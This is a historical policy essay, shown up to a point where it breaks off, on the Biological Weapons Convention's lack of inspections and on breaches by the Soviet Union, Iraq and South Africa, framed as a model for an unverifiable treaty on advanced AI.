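# The Biological Weapons Convention as a model for an AI treaty that cannot be verified

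## What the convention requires, and why it was signed without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, requires its members to give up biological and toxin weapons altogether, but it has no inspectors. It took effect on 26 March 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. *Biological Weapons Convention*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists 189 states as members and eight as non-members as of March 2026.

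People therefore cite the convention for opposite purposes. Tuzmukhamedov calls it a cornerstone of international security in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, a 2021 legal note for the United Nations. Paris calls it a weak agreement that states went on breaking, and attributes much of that weakness to the lack of inspections, in *The Expansion of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2002). This disagreement now bears on the debate over advanced AI, where governments may want limits on the most capable systems before anyone can reliably confirm that rivals observe them. The question is whether such an agreement could hold as the convention has, or would invite cheating.

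### What the parties promise

Tuzmukhamedov points out that the treaty's fifteen articles together are barely half as long as a single article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the later treaty against poison gas.

Article I legally binds each state party (a state that has ratified or acceded to the treaty) never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Toxins are poisons of the kind that living organisms make, and they cannot multiply or spread from person to person. The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use these agents or toxins for hostile ends.

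The article opens with the words "never in any circumstances," so a party that suffers a biological attack may not retaliate in kind. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, the older agreement against gas and "bacteriological" warfare, outlawed only use in war, and many governments joined it while reserving a right to retaliate with the same weapons. Paris notes that this gave them every reason to keep building stockpiles.

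Article I does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons or research on them. American officials thought a ban on use unnecessary, since a state that may not make or hold a weapon has nothing to use. The review conferences, which the parties hold about every five years, have since declared that any hostile use breaks the article. An early British draft would have forbidden research aimed at producing such weapons, but the final text's list of banned activities begins with development, and work on defences against biological attack remains lawful.

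Article III forbids parties to transfer the prohibited items to anyone or help anyone make them. Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its own territory and anywhere else under its control, which in practice means export controls and criminal or administrative penalties. Article X is in tension with Article III because it commits parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology, and to apply the treaty without hampering one another's economic development. The sale of laboratory equipment can fall under either article, depending on what the buyer intends to do with it.

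Articles V and VI cover suspected breaches. Under Article V, the parties agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem that arises, either directly or through the United Nations. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, with whatever evidence it has, and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But the Council doesn't have to investigate, and any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, forty-seven years after the treaty took effect.

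### A ban that turns on intent

Under Article I, whether a biological agent is lawful depends on its purpose. A company may keep a culture of a dangerous bacterium to make vaccines, but a government may not keep one to arm itself, even if the organism and equipment are identical. Nearly everything a biological weapons programme needs is dual use, meaning that it can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes.

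The drafters gave outsiders two things to check besides purpose, the type and quantity of an agent, but neither helps much. Tucker, in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, compares biological weapons with chemical ones. It takes tons of a chemical agent to matter on a battlefield, whereas small amounts of a biological agent can be militarily significant. A treaty can ban sarin and mustard gas outright because they have no legitimate use, but dangerous pathogens are used in vaccines and research, and a few toxins are medicines. Modern plants can also clean their equipment so thoroughly within hours that inspectors who arrive at short notice may find nothing conclusive. Tucker writes that judgements of compliance may then depend on "a subjective assessment of intent".

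This means the presence or absence of a pathogen cannot show an inspector whether a plant is making weapons. To accuse another government, a state would need other evidence, such as munitions, military orders or testimony from somebody who had worked there.

Verification in arms control means gathering and judging evidence, under agreed rules, on whether a party is keeping its obligations. Inspections are one way to do this. Paris remarks that in public debate the word usually refers only to gathering evidence, and that commentators pay less attention to interpreting it in light of what the treaty demands. That simplification may be harmless for most weapons, but with biology interpretation is the harder part, because two honest experts can inspect the same laboratory and disagree about its purpose.

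A treaty is unverifiable when its parties cannot reliably find out whether the others comply, either because they have not agreed on a way to check or because no way of checking would work well enough. The convention's parties clearly have not agreed on a way to check. People have disagreed since before the convention existed about whether any way would work well enough.

The convention is backed by a taboo, a shared belief that biological weapons are illegitimate, which is strong enough that states do not openly claim a right to them. The preamble calls the use of disease as a weapon "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", a phrase kept from the British draft. The taboo affects what governments say and do in public, but it does not let anyone see what they do in private.

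### How other treaties check

Tuzmukhamedov compares the convention with other treaties of the period, which did provide for verification. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the treaty for a nuclear-free Latin America created its own agency, and the American–Soviet agreements on strategic missiles relied on each side's satellites, radars and other means of watching from outside. The absence of any such arrangement from the convention was therefore a choice or a concession.

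The Biological Weapons Convention still has far less institutional support than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* (2017) describes a three-person support unit for the whole biological convention, which unpaid dues threatened to close. That unit put the cost of holding the parties' meetings in 2017–20 at $208,100, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*. The chemical convention has a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with its own inspectors. Dando and Whitby (2025) expect that strengthening the biological treaty effectively will require borrowing the chemical treaty's declarations, visits and inspections, but they see little chance of this soon.

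| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Yearly, under a political agreement of 1986; nobody checks them | Compulsory, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Compulsory accounts of nuclear material, to the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes, at declared sites | Yes, at declared sites |
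| Challenge inspections | None; a party may complain to the Security Council | At short notice, when a party asks for one | "Special inspections", when the agency asks for one |
| Staff | Support unit of three (2017) | Permanent secretariat with inspectors | Permanent secretariat with inspectors |
| Budget | $208,100, the estimate for meetings of the parties in 2017–20 | Yearly contributions from the parties | Yearly contributions from the agency's members |

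### Britain separates germs from gas

For most of the twentieth century, diplomats treated chemical and biological weapons as a single problem. The Geneva Protocol began as a text about gas and came to cover biological weapons when Poland suggested adding them. A disarmament conference in the 1930s tried and failed to ban production of both, and in 1962 the American and Soviet plans for general disarmament again covered both.

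Fred Mulley, a minister in the British Foreign Office, proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. In July 1968 he told the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the standing forum for arms talks in Geneva, that the Protocol had gaps and that governments should fill them for biological weapons first. He followed this with a working paper on 6 August. The stated reason, in a White Paper reprinted in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), was that going beyond the Protocol looked harder for chemical weapons, and international opinion on them less settled. Britain may have had other reasons too. Forty years later, Robinson (2008) wrote in *Bringing the CBW Conventions Closer Together* that Britain had made the proposal "for reasons that are still not entirely clear".

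On 10 July 1969 Mulley tabled a full draft treaty. It contained no inspections, but its investigation clause distinguished between the use and the production of biological weapons, which the final treaty does not. A party that believed somebody had used biological weapons against it could complain directly to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. A party that only suspected another of making such weapons had to ask the Security Council for an investigation. Mulley also submitted a draft resolution for the Council to adopt in advance, asking the Secretary-General to prepare to investigate complaints of use "without delay".

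Under this scheme no permanent member could have blocked an inquiry into an attack, because the Council would have consented beforehand. But the Secretary-General could have investigated suspicions of secret production only if the Council asked him to, and any permanent member could have vetoed that request. So even in the most demanding version proposed in these years, an inquiry into a state quietly building an arsenal, the case that matters most for a ban on possession, depended on the votes of the great powers.

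In July 1969, Mulley acknowledged in the House of Commons that inspection in advance could not guarantee against illicit manufacture (Hansard, 1969).

### Nixon's renunciation

The American government was undecided when the British draft arrived. A week earlier James Leonard, the American ambassador to the talks, had told the committee that his government was "not clear in our own minds" about a separate biological treaty. A review was already under way at the request of Melvin Laird, the defence secretary. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had made it a formal study of policy on chemical and biological weapons. According to summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird insisted that officials stop using the abbreviation "CBW", because it lumped together two programmes he wanted to keep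 apart. The Pentagon then submitted its contribution late, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline.

National Security Council staff summarized the study's advice in ten pages for a meeting on 30 October 1969. They described biological agents as cheap and highly toxic, but unreliable and hard to control. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, such weapons would probably be redundant because nuclear weapons would already have done the killing. Retaliating with them would take too long to achieve anything, because a country would have to detect a biological attack, prepare a counterattack and wait for the infection to take hold. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Incapacitating agents looked useful only for striking first at a poorly defended enemy that could not escalate.

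The same paper acknowledges that American intelligence on foreign programmes was "necessarily very limited" and that virtually any industrial nation could make the agents. The staff summed up the threat as "unclear, undefined and undetectable", yet concluded that the United States could give up its own weapons without first demanding inspections. They reasoned that if the country would gain nothing by replying in kind, a rival's secret stockpile, however alarming, was no reason to keep an American one. The only defences they could suggest were better warning devices and public health measures.

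The staff laid out four options, from a full arsenal to research for defence only. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, backed defence-only research. The staff marked the Joint Chiefs' position on the other options as uncertain. They wrote that only defence-only research would allow the United States to support the British draft, and listed verification among the matters to weigh before deciding whether to support it.

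On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States unconditionally renounced all methods of biological warfare, would confine its research to defence, and would dispose of its existing stocks. In a written statement, Nixon (1969) associated the country with the "principles and objectives" of the British draft, while promising to seek "necessary safeguards" in its wording. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. The weapons' lack of military use was only one of his motives. The case study behind the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Still, it seems unlikely that he would have made the announcement if the military had been able to name a good use for the weapons.

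On the same day, Nixon renounced only the first use of chemical weapons, and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* defined the chemical programme's purpose as deterring other nations and retaliating if deterrence failed.

### The Soviet turn and what survived

Nixon's decision did not produce a treaty, because the Soviet Union still wanted a single ban on chemical and biological weapons. It had proposed one in September 1969, with support from many of the non-aligned countries. Its representative argued that a treaty on biological weapons alone might intensify the race in chemical ones. The Americans replied that chemical weapons had been used in modern war, that many states kept them as a deterrent, and that those states would not give them up without reliable assurance that everyone else was doing the same. They said a biological ban need not wait, because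 it presented "less intractable problems", in the words of the State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*. The disagreement continued throughout 1970.

On 30 March 1971, the Soviet delegation submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. Its reasons are uncertain. That day Guhin told Kissinger, in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, that the move apparently rested partly on an assumption that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol. The Soviet ambassador had hinted at such a trade. If that was the bargain, the Soviets had to wait until December 1974 for the Senate to approve the Protocol.

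American and Soviet negotiators worked from the Soviet text and submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971. Britain spent most of its effort that year trying to restore two things the Soviet version had dropped, the express ban on use and the Secretary-General's fact-finding role. It recovered part of the ban, in the preamble and in the reference to weapons designed for hostile purposes, but not the Secretary-General's role. Article VI sends every complaint, of use or of production, to the Security Council. In November 1971 a member of Parliament, Greville Janner, asked whether the government would try at the United Nations to restore automatic fact-finding by the Secretary-General. Joseph Godber, answering for the Foreign Office, called the draft "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and warned that reopening its wording could put the whole agreement at risk (Hansard, 1971).

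The General Assembly commended the treaty on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate, and passed its own law against biological weapons the following June. China stayed out of the negotiations and in 1972 called the treaty a "sham", mainly because it did not cover chemical weapons. States began signing on 10 April 1972. The US Senate delayed the treaty while it argued with the administration over tear gas and herbicides, which the United States was using in Vietnam and which many governments thought the Geneva Protocol banned. Nobody seems to have held the treaty up to demand inspections. The Senate approved both the convention and the Protocol unanimously in December 1974, and President Ford signed the ratifications the next month.

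### The reasons for doing without inspections

Neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site inspection. Kissinger explained the American reasoning to Nixon in a memorandum in the spring of 1971. Inspection could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and biological weapons were of "questionable utility", so all agencies considered the complaint procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons" (Kissinger, 1971, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*).

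The inference marked by "hence" depends on the claim about utility. A procedure is not good enough merely because it is the only one available, but a weak check will do if the weapons are worth little. Kissinger added that the treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had "already adopted unilaterally". The United States was therefore giving up nothing it still wanted. If every other party cheated, it would be no worse off than it had chosen to be in 1969, and if some of them kept their word, it would be better off.

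The handling of chemical weapons supports this reading. In 1972 Nixon ordered a review of the American position on a chemical ban, focused on what verification methods existed, how well they worked and how far the United States could accept them. According to summaries published by the State Department, Kissinger wrote "How could we monitor?" in the margin beside a proposal to ban production and transfer. Within about a year and a half, he let this question go for biological weapons and pressed it for chemical ones. Inspecting chemical plants was no doubt more feasible, which may explain part of the contrast, but the American armed forces also meant to keep their chemical weapons.

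Officials therefore cited both the low military value of biological weapons and the difficulty of useful inspection in documents they wrote for one another at the time, which they had no reason to embellish for the public. Mulley's remark to the Commons shows that the British government shared the doubt about inspection.

American reluctance about inspections is documented, but Soviet refusal, probably the explanation most people would give, is an inference. It is plausible because Moscow had resisted inspection on its territory in other negotiations, above all over nuclear tests, and Kissinger may have had this in mind when he wrote of what was "attainable". Yet neither his memorandum nor Guhin's mentions a Soviet refusal in these talks. The British had left inspections out of their draft in 1969, nearly two years before the Soviet delegation agreed to discuss a separate treaty at all, and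 Kissinger named intrusion on the United States before intrusion on the Soviet Union. Still, an expected refusal might have had the same effect as an actual one.

The case for a treaty without inspections rested mainly on the judgement that biological weapons were worth little. The United States had made that judgement about its own position, as a nuclear power with no good use for them. Its officials knew of no country that considered the weapons important to its security, but they had also admitted that they could see little of what other countries were doing. The Soviet leadership had reached a different view. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme for twenty years, from about the time it signed the convention.

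## Secret weapons programmes in member states, 1972–1995

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and receive other states' ratifications. The treaty bound all three from March 1975, and the Soviet government was in breach from the first day. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the decision behind the breach to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the existing weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. In both accounts, Soviet leaders chose to expand the programme before they signed the convention in April 1972, so they cannot have been reacting to how other parties behaved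 under it.

Iraq and South Africa also ran biological weapons programmes in these years, both far smaller than the Soviet one. Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it, while South Africa was a full party.

### A military programme behind a civilian front

The Soviet programme began in 1928, and for four decades its scientists worked with bacteria and viruses much as they found them in nature. In the early 1970s the leadership decided to apply genetic engineering, which foreign biologists were only just developing. It divided the work between Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973, and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Biopreparat passed for a civilian body, which was believable in a country with a large biotechnology industry, but it reported to a directorate of the armed forces' General Staff.

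Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production sites, besides a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were reserve facilities, meant to start production if war with the United States seemed near. Published estimates of the workforce run as high as 65,000. Nobody outside Russia can check these figures against the programme's records, which Zilinskas says are still classified. His 2012 history with Leitenberg relied heavily on interviews with former Biopreparat staff, who could describe their own institutes but lacked the clearance to know how the leadership reached its decisions.

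The treaty did make the Soviet programme more secret. Zilinskas writes that the government classified it more highly than even its nuclear weapons work, because the biological programme was about to become illegal. By keeping the weapons secret, the government gave up using them to deter enemies, who would not know they existed.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Reports reached the Western press early the next year. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American agencies blamed an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. The dispute lasted more than a decade.

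In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak travelled to the United States and presented the official version in detail. They described 96 cases, 79 from eating bad meat and 17 through the skin. Several independent American scientists attended, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had been asking Moscow for permission to investigate. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that they thought the Soviet doctors had made a plausible case, though one that needed more evidence. The case was false, but it had partly persuaded well-informed specialists even after they had asked questions.

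Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, from gravestones, from notes that pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies, and from interviews with survivors and relatives. They marked on a map where each of 66 patients had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April 1979. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther out along the same line, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, one of them 50 kilometres away.

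Weather records from the local airport show that, in the days before the first people fell ill, the wind blew along that line only on Monday 2 April. It seldom did so again that month. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it, which began that same Monday. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site that day.

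This evidence is about as strong as a retrospective investigation can produce, but it establishes a leak, not a weapons programme. Officials at the site said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the convention allows. A statement by Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979, resolved more than the map could. In May 1992 the press quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Even then, the head of the committee he had set up to oversee biological and chemical disarmament publicly doubted it.

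Inspectors could probably have exposed the leak within weeks if the Soviet government had given them a street map, access to the hospital wards and autopsy rooms, and permission to interview residents at home. They wouldn't have needed to enter Compound 19, since Meselson's team established the leak without interviewing anyone there. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any such inquiry in the Security Council.

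### Two defectors and a round of visits

By the mid-1980s American and British officials had considerable evidence that the Soviet Union was running an offensive programme. It came from national intelligence, which is what a state learns about others by its own means, such as satellites, intercepted messages, agents and defectors. But their leaders did not confront Moscow until after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates his arrival to late October and Zilinskas to March. Pasechnik could describe the programme from inside, and both governments found him credible.

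The United States and Britain protested jointly in March 1990. By Leitenberg's count, President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher, their ministers and their ambassadors raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied everything. Leitenberg, who has studied Politburo papers from 1986 to 1992, is certain that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but adds that Soviet generals habitually lied to Gorbachev too, and that he was losing control of the country at the time. The same papers contain a November 1986 proposal to destroy the weapons stockpile and keep the rest of the programme, which would have removed the most incriminating evidence a visitor could find while preserving the capacity to rearm.

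Gorbachev agreed to visits, and in January 1991 an American and British team saw four Biopreparat institutes, which they chose because Pasechnik had known them well. Months of negotiation over terms had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute officials closed off laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. At another a technician admitted to working on smallpox, but his superiors contradicted him. Elsewhere the hosts passed off test chambers as equipment for agricultural projects. When a Soviet team visited four American sites that December, it saw decaying remnants from before 1969 but announced that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

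Kanatjan Alibekov, a member of the Soviet delegation on those exchanges, defected to the United States in 1992 and later took the name Ken Alibek. As a deputy director of Biopreparat, he had seen more of the organisation than Pasechnik had, and he confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived its visitors.

Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 under American pressure. He promised to close it and dismiss the officers in charge, but Leitenberg reports that they kept their posts. More defectors came out, and that September the United States and Britain, convinced that work was continuing, obtained a new agreement from Russia, the Trilateral Statement. Russia agreed to open its non-military biological sites to visits at any time, and its military sites later.

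The visits of October 1993 and January 1994 covered four civilian sites, one of which the 1991 team had already seen. Each round allowed visits to only four sites, and the Russians defined a site by its legal ownership. A suspicious building next door therefore counted as another site, and the visitors could see it only if they gave up a site elsewhere. Even so, at three of the four sites the teams found signs of weapons work since 1975, including production halls hardened against attack and safety features far beyond what the current work required.

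Russia insisted on return visits, and its inspectors went to a government animal-disease laboratory, a vaccine firm in Liverpool and two plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and agreed to the visits only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. The episode turned the American pharmaceutical industry against inspections, which affected the protocol that diplomats were about to negotiate.

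The Russians never opened their military laboratories. The Americans and British handed over confidential accounts of their own past programmes, but the Russian account they eventually got in return was far from complete. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks and Yeltsin for giving up responsibility for the subject. That seems right but incomplete, because Washington had also lost interest. It had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed. The exchange ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans did not answer.

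Western aid programmes opened the former Biopreparat and agricultural sites to outsiders, and Leitenberg is satisfied that these sites turned to legitimate work. Three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when he wrote in 2014. Zilinskas reports that under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

The visits of the 1990s suggest that regular inspections from 1975 would have raised suspicion early but proved little. Trained visitors noticed locked rooms, contradictory stories and buildings too strong for their stated purpose, even when their hosts controlled the tour. But they relied on a defector's information to choose which institutes to visit and to judge what their hosts said. A regime based on Soviet declarations would have sent inspectors to the wrong places. If inspectors could have demanded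 access anywhere, they would have met the same refusals that the trilateral teams met at military sites. A refusal can be informative, but the Americans and British already suspected the worst of those laboratories and still could not get in.

### Why Moscow expanded the programme

One common explanation, for which there is some evidence, is that the Soviet leadership did not believe Nixon. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation under the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and Petrovsky complained that the visit had been superficial. Former Biopreparat scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had briefed all of them on a continuing American programme. The KGB's claim was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies, so a tour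 of the closed laboratories could not disprove it.

American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about weapons research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that a secret offensive programme was still running. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the deception may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax programme. Two years later Leitenberg concluded that it had not influenced the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since the false messages might have affected the size of one part of the programme without causing the whole.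 Leitenberg points out that the Central Committee papers never mention the American deception, but the earliest of them date from 1986, fifteen years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence that the deception had no influence.

Soviet scientists and middle-ranking officers may have sincerely believed that the American programme was continuing, but their superiors had reason to know better. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known it was over, and that they may not have told their subordinates or the decision-makers. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found an American programme in the twenty years after 1971.

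A second explanation is that a secret arsenal was worth more once rivals had disarmed. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, the Soviet General Staff believed around 1970 that it lagged behind the United States in strategic weapons, and it worried about China after the border fighting of 1969. It reasoned that biological weapons that nobody else knew of or had prepared for could surprise an enemy and hamper its recovery from a nuclear war. Zilinskas also quotes Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971 that the country would continue massive military programmes while it took advantage of better relations with the West.

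This reconstruction is partly guesswork, as Zilinskas acknowledges, because none of the people he interviewed had seen the war plans. It is also hard to reconcile with the delivery systems the Soviet military built. Leitenberg found that these could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, and he found no evidence for reports of biological warheads on intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were therefore Europe and China, and the programme was poorly designed if its aim was to gain an advantage over the United States after a nuclear exchange.

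The third explanation concerns the people who stood to gain. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind and that the leadership would sooner pay for weapons than for medicine. "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," he is supposed to have said, though Zilinskas allows that the line may be apocryphal. According to Pasechnik, who heard it from friends, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to urge a programme on the scale of the Soviet nuclear project. Several of his former colleagues doubted that he cared about the weapons at all. His military ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the old biological programme, which was stagnating. Smirnov's opponents in the Defence Ministry argued that nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, essentially what Nixon's staff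 had concluded in 1969, but they lost the argument.

Almost nobody in the Soviet system could question the decision to expand the biological weapons programme. Brezhnev left military questions to the generals, and military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to win funds for projects the generals favoured. Bureaucratic interest is probably the best explanation for the timing and scale of the expansion. Its promoters cited fear of an American programme and hope of an advantage, whether or not they believed these arguments. However, most of the testimony comes from scientists, who may overrate the role of scientists.

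On this reading, inspections in the United States would not have dissuaded Moscow, since the Soviet programme went ahead even though Petrovsky saw the American laboratories being emptied. Inspections in the Soviet Union might have had more effect, because Zilinskas lists a high probability of keeping the secret among the six factors behind Moscow's decision.

### Iraq under inspection

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, so its biological weapons programme was not strictly a breach for most of the time it ran.

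The most detailed account of the programme comes from Iraq's late confessions. UN inspectors summarised these in the *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) but did not vouch for them. By Iraq's account, the government decided to acquire biological weapons in 1974. A first institute achieved little and closed in 1978. Work resumed in 1985 with a staff of ten, and in 1988 Iraq began building a dedicated factory at Al Hakam. When war broke out in January 1991, it had 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents. Other governments had suspected a programme. Western newspapers had reported on a research centre at Salman Pak, and Britain had vaccinated troops against anthrax.

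In April 1991 the Security Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to enforce it. UNSCOM's powers went far beyond those of any treaty inspectorate. Iraq had to disclose everything, including its records, and UNSCOM could inspect sites without notice, fly its own surveillance aircraft and question personnel. An oil embargo stayed in place meanwhile. UNSCOM carried out its first biological inspection at Salman Pak that August, and Iraq said the laboratory there tested food and drink. For the next four years Iraq claimed to have had only a small defensive research project with ten staff.

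Trade records exposed Iraq's secret programme. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM's inspectors compared the equipment and growth media (nutrients for culturing bacteria) that Iraq had imported with what it could show it had used. Foreign governments helped with information about suppliers. *Unveiling the horrors* (Down To Earth, 1995) reports that 17 tonnes of growth media were at issue. After the review, the inspectors interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They reached a "firm assessment", later quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, a British official investigation, that Iraq's declarations were fundamentally wrong. This method let the inspectors check whether the amounts added up without having to judge what a plant was intended for.

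On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. UNSCOM, the United Nations inspection body, suspected that Iraq had invented production figures to account for missing growth media. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and admitted that it had put agents into bombs and warheads. It blamed Kamel for hiding the weapons. On 20 August UNSCOM took possession of a large cache of documents.

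The dates do not support the common claim that Kamel revealed the programme. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) places the commission's meeting with him in Amman on the evening of 22 August, five days after Iraq's fuller confession. Iraq apparently confessed because it feared what he would say. The inspectors had already extracted the admission of an offensive programme without him, and his flight led Iraq to disclose the weapons and the papers. In December 1995 the commission reported that the new information had confirmed what it had believed for some time (United Nations, 1995).

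Inspectors with exceptional powers took a little over four years to get a first admission, and six more weeks to learn about the weapons. They visited the main factory, Al Hakam, more than twenty times in the six months after April 1995 and had cameras installed there. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), UNSCOM acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it in those first four years, and that it had needed to revise earlier favourable reports to the Security Council, mostly because it had taken Iraqi declarations at face value. The inspections had been slow and had at times given false reassurance.

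Iraq also gained little by confessing. After the July admission, *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* (Aita, 1995) reported that the Security Council had apparently put off considering whether to lift the embargo. UNSCOM had Al Hakam demolished in 1996, but Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, without supervision or adequate records, and could no longer prove what it had destroyed. Inspectors had struggled to find the programme, and they found it even harder to certify that it was gone. In 1999 they still could not verify Iraq's biological declaration. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no biological weapons stockpile.

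An ordinary treaty inspectorate, with no embargo behind it and fewer rights of access, would presumably have done worse. But even a modest inspectorate could compare imports with use where a country has to buy its materials abroad, because the comparison depends on what foreign suppliers can report. This method would have been less useful against the Soviet Union, which had a large biotechnology industry of its own.

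### South Africa's Project Coast

South Africa ratified the convention in 1975, so the treaty bound it when its armed forces began Project Coast, a chemical and biological programme, in 1981. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran the programme through front companies. One of them, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories near Pretoria, did the biological work. The programme was tiny compared with the Soviet one, and there is no good evidence that it produced biological weapons for the battlefield. It supplied covert units with poisons and bacterial cultures for killing opponents of apartheid.

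Outsiders seem to have known little about South Africa's programme during the 1980s. In 1992 President F. W. de Klerk ordered a general to investigate the army's secret units, and the programme wound down from the following year. In April 1994, shortly before the first democratic election, American and British diplomats confronted de Klerk with what their governments had learned. They were particularly worried that Wouter Basson, who had led the programme and had been travelling to Libya, might sell his knowledge.

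The public learned of the programme by accident, after police arrested Basson in January 1997 on suspicion of dealing in illegal drugs and came across trunks full of project documents. In 1998, several of the programme's scientists testified about it at hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which the new government had set up to examine apartheid-era crimes. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

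Routine inspections would probably have missed Project Coast. A commercial laboratory that kept dangerous cultures and experimented on animals would not have looked unusual, and the programme needed only small quantities because it armed assassins. Trade records would not have helped much either, for the same reasons. The most incriminating evidence to emerge was a list of items the laboratory had given to covert operatives. An inspector might have found the list on an unannounced visit with the right to search the files, but no treaty inspectorate of the period had that right over a private company's papers. The scientists who could have explained the list spoke publicly only after the government they had worked for was gone, to a commission that could offer amnesty in return for a full confession.

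## The annual declarations since 1986

In September 1986, while the Soviet Union was still running its secret weapons programme, the convention's second review conference agreed that every party should report once a year on certain laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, and its scientists' publications and foreign contacts. Diplomats call these reports confidence-building measures. The conference wanted them "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Nobody checks the reports, but they remain the convention's only formal tool for openness between governments.

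### What the forms ask

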